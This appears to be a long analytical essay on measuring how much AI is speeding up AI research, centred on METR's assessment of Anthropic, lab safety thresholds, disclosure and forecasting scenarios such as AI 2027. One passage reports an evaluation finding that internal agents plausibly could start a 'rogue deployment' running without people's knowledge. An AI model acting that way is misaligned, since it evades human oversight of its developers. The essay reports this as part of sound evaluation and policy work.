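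The larger factor depends almost entirely on one model and its release date. Forecasting AI Futures, reading Anthropic's chart by eye, puts the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at about 8 points in two months, or 48 a year. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview a month later, the same gain would have been 32 a year. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

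Todd reviewed this evidence in spring 2026 and concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress had begun to accelerate. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Todd thought the jump probably came from chance or an unusually large training run. He considered faster researchers a less likely cause, because he calculated that the 1.6-fold uplift Greenblatt estimated would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He proposed checking whether the next one or two major models were also above trend.

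METR's assessment partly answers that question. It includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier figure, in its system card for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 without the newest models.

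METR's central estimate looks less secure when the method changes. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Some of Anthropic's gain may therefore come from catching up with other companies. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look more like an acceleration than it was.

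Still, several models above trend are much better evidence than Mythos Preview alone. The public index can't refute METR's finding, because outsiders who follow only released models see new capabilities months late, or never if a company doesn't release the model.

### How fast does compute efficiency improve?

Compute efficiency should be a better guide to the effect of research, because it excludes the contribution of larger training runs. If it triples in a year, a laboratory can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that differ greatly. One is a threefold improvement per year for pre-training, while two that cover the whole process of building a model are 3.5-fold and tenfold.

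Researchers usually estimate efficiency gains as the part of the improvement in capabilities that growth in training compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figure makes the efficiency estimate wrong too. Suppose a new model is as good as its predecessor would have been with 12 times the training compute. Efficiency tripled if the laboratory used 4 times as much compute, but rose sixfold if it used only twice as much. Public figures for training compute since 2024 are scarce, so an outsider could easily mistake one case for the other.

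Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, find that pre-training efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. If many new methods work only in large models, automated researchers could discover algorithms that don't help much until the laboratory has more chips. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building large models and had little reason to look for anything else. In that case, automated research might still make substantial progress with a fixed supply of chips.

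Doubling the rate of efficiency growth would turn a threefold annual improvement into a ninefold one. Existing estimates already span almost that range, so comparing an old estimate with a new one from a different team can't show that AI has accelerated research. To show that, a laboratory would have to apply the same method to its own models from before and after it adopted agents, using its records of training compute.

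### What made Anthropic's models improve faster?

The Mythos jump shows how hard it is to attribute an acceleration to AI. The model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as some evidence that it is about five times larger. On the slope Cunningham and colleagues use, five times the training compute would add about 10 points to the index, more than the 8-point jump. More compute could therefore explain the jump without any help from AI, although price is only a rough guide to training compute.

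In its system card, Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said that interviews with the people involved had confirmed this. It did not publish the details because they could help competitors. If Anthropic is right, human researchers can sometimes produce sudden progress without much help from AI, so a steeper slope alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration since October 2025. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation to AI, but others remain. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, and its staff more than doubled. More people and more chips for experiments could have sped up research even if training runs kept growing at their usual rate. METR reviewed staffing data and thinks other factors probably contributed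 more than AI did in late 2025, but that AI's share has grown since.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR arrived at 80 per cent, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also reports no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Zvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* how many people have shortened their forecasts since the report. They were responding to the same report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

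AI could also cause a real but brief acceleration. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The low fruit is picked quickly, but the rest may still need people. As in the bottleneck formula, if agents can reduce only half of a training run's cost, they can never cut the total by more than half. An index might then rise steeply for a year before returning to its old slope.

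Training pauses in 2026 also complicate comparisons over short periods. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in Anthropic's riskier training environments. Losing two weeks of progress lowers a year's growth by only about 4 per cent, but it lowers growth between two models released two months apart by nearly a quarter. Growth would then appear to accelerate in the next interval even if AI's contribution had stayed the same. Analysts should leave out weeks when training stopped, or at least avoid starting a trend line there.

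### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models, treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a "dramatic acceleration" if the doubling lasts and AI is the cause. These conditions make sense, because a single large training run could double the pace for a few months without any automation. They also leave room for judgement when the evidence is borderline.

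Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview relied on both conditions. On one reading, its index grew far more than twice as fast as before, but the company attributed the gains it could identify to people and said it did not know whether the faster growth would continue. It also used its uplift conversion to argue that AI assistance could not yet double the pace of progress.

The margin has since narrowed. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. That estimate allows for a doubling but doesn't demonstrate one, so on this evidence Opus 5.5 did not meet the test. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was also below 2.

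Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic now appears to have crossed the threshold, though she did not present this as a formal finding of the assessment. If growth is 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. But the earlier rate already included some help from AI. If that help had made progress 20 per cent faster, AI's total effect would be a factor of about 2.1. Anthropic could therefore pass or fail depending on the baseline used, which could be its pace in early 2025 or the pace its researchers would manage without AI.

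Sam McCandlish has said that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stands against its policy. That analysis would be easier to judge if, before seeing the next results, Anthropic fixed the baseline, the models it will count and how long the doubling must last.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI progress could double in speed and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate how strong the feedback must be for acceleration to sustain itself, using points on Epoch AI's index as the unit.

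They assume compute efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. On that basis, a laboratory has to increase its research effort by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Improving a model by one point on the index takes an efficiency gain of about 15 per cent. A model that is one point better must therefore increase research effort by more than 15 per cent, or the process slows down.

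The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If uplift rose from zero to fourfold between the two models, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. This is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate uplift and labour is only one input to research. Using Greenblatt's 1.6 instead of 4 gives 3 per cent, and the feedback would then have to be five times stronger to sustain itself. Naam estimates 5 to 10 times stronger.

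But the threshold is uncertain too. If compute efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. However, the tenfold estimate fits the index poorly. Combined with four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, it implies that the index should rise by about 24 or 25 points a year, whereas Epoch AI measures a rise of about 15. With threefold efficiency growth, the implied rise is 16 to 18 points.

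Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency still improved only at the old rate despite the extra effort, the return to research would be lower than assumed and the threshold would be higher.

The feedback could have strengthened recently without this being clear from an average over 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model that they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15 per cent a point, productivity doubles in about five points, which Anthropic's index has recently gained roughly every two months. If the polls are accurate, the feedback would be somewhere near the threshold, but METR's doubts about them apply here too.

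Economists and technology writers disagree about whether AI progress will speed up. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. Two of the economists who worked on the feedback calculation write in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming.

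A laboratory could measure the feedback much better by randomly giving some researchers its newest model and others the previous one. If the models differed by four index points and the first group got 30 per cent more done, each point would raise output by about 7 per cent. Researchers might be more willing to join this trial than one that removes AI completely, and the laboratory could repeat it with each new model to see whether the effect of a point was growing.

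## What can outsiders see, and who can verify it?

METR could tell that Anthropic's models were improving faster only because the company showed it test scores for models it had not released. Most other measures of AI research automation also depend on what a laboratory chooses to show, and to whom. AI companies have supplied most of the public's information about the technology and its risks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

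### Four levels of access

| Who can see the data | Examples | Who can check them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone | Scores of released models on public tests, traces of AI in public code, rough researcher headcount | Anyone with the skill and money to repeat the work |
| Anyone, if the laboratory publishes them | Share of code written by AI, share of research that AI leads, staff polls, number of agents | Nobody, unless the laboratory opens its records |
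| Selected evaluators or regulators | Scores of unreleased models, training compute, spending on agents' inference, private risk reports | The evaluator or regulator, but not the public |
| Only the laboratory, as far as outsiders know | AI's part in major decisions, permission lists, researchers' time logs, defects by level of review | Nobody outside |

The four measures in the last row are the best evidence of whether people still direct the research. Zvi quotes METR's summary of the data it saw at Anthropic, which includes training compute, spending on agents' inference, headcount and internal documents on research that AI did autonomously. None of the four measures is on that list, although Anthropic redacted the detailed version. Some laboratories may not collect these measures.

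When laboratories choose which figures to publish, they are likely to choose flattering ones. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that a company selling AI agents has a reason to withhold a study in which people working with AI did much better than AI alone.

Data can become more public over time. Anthropic, for example, had to disclose its computing costs when it prepared to sell shares. Because a company that misleads investors risks legal penalties, those figures deserve more trust than a number in a blog post, though accounting categories are poorly suited to measuring research automation.

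### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Laboratories set their own thresholds for dangerous levels of automation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

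The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. The acceleration threshold applies when AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation threshold applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

A laboratory where AI had doubled the pace of progress would be at the threshold in Anthropic's policy but far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so an outsider couldn't tell whether the laboratory had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's High level is also hard to check because it concerns uplift, which researchers have to judge by imagining how they would work with a human assistant instead of an AI one.

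### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses the use of models inside a company. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

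New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's model. Illinois' SB 315 also covers frontier developers. METR has published a guide for lab staff that covers all these rules.

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the market, so a model that a laboratory used only for its own research could largely escape it. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, and signatories report their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office. Signatories are also expected to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the Code doesn't clarify what counts as appropriate.

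The California and New York laws and the European rules do not require a developer to report its task share, uplift or acceleration. A developer could comply with California's rule by sending a summary that concludes the risk is low and includes none of these figures. The reliability of such a summary depends on the evidence behind it, which outsiders rarely see.

### A survey of sixteen people

Outsiders saw some of the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Anthropic concentrated on AI research, the field it knows best, and treated it as an early proxy for the others. It argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic,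 so the overall risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who put the chance at 2 per cent would have given the same result as 16 who put it at 45 per cent. The survey could therefore support the claim that few of these employees expected the model to reach this level, but not that the chance was very low.

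Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but five had initially chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 15, with one answer missing.

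Following up only on answers that implied high risk could also bias the result. Some of the 11 employees who chose "unlikely" might have changed their minds too if Anthropic had contacted them. METR read summaries of the follow-ups and saw no sign of strong pressure. METR was also concerned about the survey's wording. The title named the safety level at issue, the introduction said that staff answers would help determine whether the model had reached it, and a table heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

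A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic only tried to rule out full automation. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people set the overall direction. METR thinks this human-directed scenario could still make AI progress enormously faster, so METR said it was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

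METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. If a laboratory kept a model for its own research, outsiders would have no record of public use, and the staff survey would matter much more.

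Anthropic planned two corrections in response. METR expected it to disclose the missing answer and specify that the survey concerned only "modest" software improvements. METR therefore published an updated review alongside the original. The corrections would make the report more accurate but wouldn't give the survey more respondents or finer answer options. METR recommended both, along with more neutral wording, an option for a chance below 1 per cent, and leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

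### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

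The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. That autumn, METR estimated the factor at about 2 and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. But 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's policy, so a tiny difference in wording put the company on the safer side of it. Anthropic may sincerely have believed that the factor was below 2, but readers needed the central estimate and the range to understand how close it was, and Anthropic could have published both without revealing how its research works. KSL reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

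### Evaluators inside the laboratories

METR's review took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, and by then METR had also run a pilot at four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators tested the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information, including how the companies used those models. They concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

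Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes an evaluation in which four competing companies let the same evaluator examine sensitive information during the same month. The evaluation did not measure how much research AI does, but a comparison of the companies' automation would need this kind of access. The evaluators could also read the models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer or act. They gave each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence the evaluators could publish.

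METR assessed acceleration at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with much deeper access. It interviewed about 15 key staff, and Anthropic withheld relevant data in only a few cases. Much of METR's report, which is about 100 pages long, is not public.

| METR's work | Companies | What METR could examine | Redactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report | Four | Internal models and how the companies used them | None important to the conclusions, except where noted |
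| Review of the February risk report | Anthropic | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | None |
| Assessment of acceleration | Anthropic | Scores of unreleased models, computing data, staff polls and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The evidence that would best explain the acceleration would also help a competitor most. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that publication "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But Infobae reports that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

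METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. If METR had lacked these rights, readers might have assumed that the public evidence was complete. For the spring review, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It didn't, but an evaluator who knows that a company could block a report may write a milder one. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not stop publication.

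The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September are a separate project from METR's assessment. Amodei named METR as a suitable candidate, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said in November that METR's assessment had begun well before Anthropic's promise, so the assessment doesn't show that the embedded evaluators have started work.

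Compared with a team that visits for 11 weeks, permanent evaluators could better reassess possible bottlenecks as new models arrive and check whether staff are really reviewing agents' work. But their access to a company's records is of limited use to the public unless they can publish what they find.

There may also be too few people to do the work. METR struggles to hire enough researchers, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Keeping a team inside every frontier laboratory would be even harder to staff than occasional assessments.

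### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

Anthropic had strong reasons to make its automation look impressive in late 2026. It was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, and a model that helps build its successor appeals to investors. In *AI #192*, thezvi notes that the company talks to investors differently than it does elsewhere. Strong results also help a laboratory recruit researchers, who may want to work where progress is fastest.

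Evidence of rapid automation also supports Amodei's call for a slowdown. President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, so a company that wanted governments to act had a political reason, as well as a financial one, to present the most striking figures it could.

A laboratory might also have reasons to report a low level of automation. It might want to stay below a threshold in its own policy, avoid regulation, or keep competitors from learning what works. It might also worry about the public's reaction. Chan and colleagues suggest that a result showing AI working alone did better than people could increase fears of unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

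A company can act on both kinds of motive by choosing different measures for different audiences. In August Anthropic said that AI had probably not yet doubled the speed of its research, and in September it announced that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development. Both statements could be accurate, since the first concerns acceleration and the second concerns task share. But an investor might remember the rising share, while a regulator might focus on the speedup being less than double. Requiring laboratories to report the same set of measures every time would make this selection harder.

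Evaluators have interests that may bias their findings. They may not want to anger companies they depend on for early access, or they may be quick to see catastrophic risk because their mission is to study it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, which it also uses in its own research, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists there, 12 were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China.

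The assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against the second bias. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its conclusion went against its earlier view. But one organisation has done much of the independent work in this area, and few others would have the access needed to notice if it made a systematic mistake.

### Confidential reports, industry totals and audits

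Confidential reporting would protect trade secrets while giving governments data that the public can't have. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with four measures: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, the division of computing power, and the capital share. The two versions of Anthropic's August report suggest that a company may be more candid in private. A regulator that received both versions could require the company to correct a public statement that gave a misleading impression of the private one.

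The regulator would need staff who can recognise weak evidence. METR's specialists spent seven weeks on one section of one company's risk report. California's office could receive a summary from each large developer every three months. If it filed the summaries without checking them, the companies would have little reason to improve the evidence behind them.

Industry-wide averages can inform the public without exposing any one company, but they can also hide the company where AI has sped up progress the most. If AI has made progress 1.2 times as fast at three companies and 3 times as fast at a fourth, the average is 1.65, which looks much less alarming than 3. A government could also publish the highest figure without naming the company. Averages protect companies poorly when there are only a few of them, because each can remove its own number and work out the average of its rivals.

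A total across companies also has no clear meaning if one company counts autocomplete as AI-written code and another counts only the work of agents. METR (2025) planned for its work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring to inform both company risk management and government tracking of risk. A common evaluator could apply one definition everywhere, but it would need access to every company, including those with the most to hide.

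Of the three remedies, only audits can check a figure against the records behind it. But audits are slow, and AI may improve considerably before the results appear. Their value to the public depends on what the auditor can publish.

A laboratory could avoid much of the secrecy problem by publishing a few totals and having an auditor confirm them, as companies do with their accounts. Investors can learn a company's revenue without seeing every invoice because an auditor has checked a sample of the records against agreed rules. Similarly, the public could learn, for example, that AI had made a laboratory's progress 1.8 times as fast, with an uncertainty range and a fixed baseline for comparison, without learning which training methods were responsible. Laboratories and auditors would first have to agree on rules for AI research, which nobody has written yet.

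Lawmakers could also demand the unredacted evidence. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see METR's full report. Committee members could then question the company about the evidence without publishing it, if they had advisers who understood the technical material and could keep it secure.

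## Which readings would tell the scenarios apart early?

An auditor can confirm that a laboratory's figures are accurate, but an accurate figure is still weak evidence about the future if every scenario would produce it. How much a reading should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is in one scenario than in another:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the reading in scenario A / probability of the reading in scenario B)

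Suppose someone considers the closed loop and the stall equally likely, then learns that AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code. If this reading has a probability of 0.95 in the closed loop and 0.90 in the stall, the even odds shift to only 1.06 to 1 in favour of the closed loop. A sustained jump in compute efficiency might have a probability of 0.60 in the closed loop and 0.05 in the stall. Seeing one would shift the even odds to 12 to 1, raising the probability of the closed loop from 50 to 92 per cent. Seeing no jump would lower it from 50 to 30 per cent.

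These probabilities are only illustrative, and they assume that the measurement is right. If data errors produced a false jump one time in five when there was no real one, an apparent jump would move the odds to only 2.8 to 1. Such errors are plausible because existing estimates of compute efficiency differ so much.

### How each measure would move

In the table, a dagger (†) marks an inference. The other entries follow Toner and colleagues or Anthropic's descriptions of the scenarios.

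| Measure | Stall | Human-directed | Closed loop | When it moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of code written by AI | Near 100%† | Near 100%† | Near 100%† | Early, but saturates before the scenarios diverge† |
| Time horizon on checkable tasks | Levels off | Keeps rising† | Keeps rising† | Early |
| Tests of research ideas and strategy | AI stays behind good researchers | AI improves, but people still judge better† | AI matches good researchers | Perhaps only shortly before full automation |
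| Uplift | Levels off† | Keeps rising | No longer applies† | As AI takes on the work† |
| Share of research that AI leads | Levels off† | High, except in setting directions | Near 100%, including directions | Late |
| Internal inference relative to customer use | Flat† | Rises† | Rises steeply† | Late |
| Number of researchers | Little change† | Rises† | Falls† | Late |
| Compute efficiency | Improves more slowly† | Improves faster† | Improves much faster, if chips allow† | As the research succeeds† |
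| Gap between internal and public models | Small† | May widen | May widen a lot† | Before outsiders see the new models† |

Measures of pace mostly distinguish the stall from the other two scenarios, and are much worse at distinguishing the human-directed scenario from the closed loop. Anthropic argues that acceleration could keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because each person would direct far more work. Fast progress therefore wouldn't show that people had stopped directing the research. Tests of research ideas and strategy come closest to distinguishing all three, but their scores may rise too late to give much warning.

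### Do the rival views predict different things?

Toner and colleagues mark which of the Georgetown workshop's indicators seem especially valuable and which seem especially feasible to collect now.

| | Especially feasible now | Other indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Especially valuable | Ability to do long tasks; pace of AI research progress; researchers' impressions | Ability to do messy tasks; ability to learn new facts and skills on the job; size and difficulty of the work delegated to AI |
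| Other indicators | Tests of engineering; tests of conducting experiments; gap between internal and public models | Tests of research ideas; tests of strategy and leadership; division of research spending; hiring patterns; kinds of work involved in research |

Messy tasks have vague instructions, need a lot of context or lack a clear measure of success. Two of the workshop's more specific suggestions would help show whether AI or people run the research. A laboratory could compare how much computing power it gives to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people. It could also record the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship.

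People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make similar predictions for the early stages. In the workshop's explosion model, AI first makes research perhaps 20 per cent more productive, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive. In its model based on Amdahl's law, AI also takes over more and more work until it reaches activities it cannot automate, so a 20 per cent gain fits both models.

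Sceptics and people who expect fast progress disagree about what will happen to particular bottlenecks. For example, AI models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict rapid improvement once better ones arrived. But if the models did improve, the sceptic could reply that the task had been unusually easy to specify and score, and that harder work would still be difficult to automate. The disagreement can be tested only if both sides say in advance which bottleneck matters and when they expect it to be overcome.

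Benchmark forecasts alone can't tell the scenarios apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic should have supplemented its forecast of powerful AI with intermediate predictions that could have been checked before the final date.

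Workshop participants also disagreed about how quickly automated AI research would affect the rest of the world. If AI can learn a new field from little data and without long rounds of trial and error, large effects could follow almost immediately. Otherwise, there could be a delay that gives governments time to respond. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI needs less data to learn new tasks as research becomes more automated, which would help show how much time governments would have after a late warning.

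### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes unusually specific predictions. It follows a fictional company that uses its own models to speed up AI research, and it gives a multiplier for the pace of algorithmic progress at each stage. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in a week as it would have in a week and a half without AI.

The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. The third column of the table is calculated from these assumptions.

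| Date in the scenario | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of all AI progress | Role of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Helps researchers, mainly with coding |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | Works in teams, each managed by a researcher |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | Does all the coding |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | Does most of the research, while the best people add ideas and planning |
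| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | Can do all the intellectual work of AI research |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | Each copy is better at AI research than any person |

At a multiplier of 10, three months bring as much algorithmic progress as two and a half years did at the old pace. At a multiplier of 50, they bring twelve and a half years' worth. Quarterly reports could therefore give useful warning early in this scenario but be far out of date a few months later.

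Internal inference could still take up a small share of computing power at that stage. In the scenario, algorithms are improving ten times as fast as before by June 2027, but the company uses only 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 coding agents and 25 per cent for experiments.

METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which corresponds to a multiplier of 3. The scenario reaches that multiplier in January 2027. But METR's rough range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3 times. The ends of that range correspond to multipliers of 1.6 and 5, which the scenario reaches about a year apart. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic is ahead of the scenario or behind it.

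In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and wrote that several members of the team expected slower progress.

### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, partly because 7 of them concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

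The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. Uplift was also well below the prediction, although much of the shortfall came from overestimating the starting point. Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year was close to their original figure for the start.

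In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded it again in August 2026 and put actual progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. This grade left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The group also found that the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026 was clearly wrong.

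A close match between events so far and the scenario's schedule is weak evidence that its later stages will happen. The scenario's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. In the scenario, AI's own research doesn't begin to have a major effect on those trends until 2027. Someone who expected a stall in 2027 could have extended the same trends and made almost the same predictions for 2026.

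Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that data from the end of 2026 would settle whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. For that date, their scenario has an uplift of 1.9 for AI software research as a whole and annual revenue of $55 billion at the leading company. In the model behind it, the 80 per cent time horizon reaches about three working weeks. The forecasters' newer model implies a horizon of about a year for the same pace of progress.

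### Uplift, time horizon and revenue

The AI Futures Project now uses coding uplift, time horizons and revenue to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Its forecasters give most weight to uplift. The simple version of their method assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a constant rate, so that

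months to go = d × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is today's uplift, T is the uplift an automated coder would provide and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs.

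| Uplift today | Doubling time | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 4, as in Anthropic's March poll | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.2, near the top of METR's late-2025 estimates | 5 months | 33 months |

The doubling time is hard to estimate. In Anthropic's polls, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain doubled about every two months. But the earlier poll covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later one covered research staff more broadly. Kokotajlo also allows for the unusually large jump in ability with Mythos Preview, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

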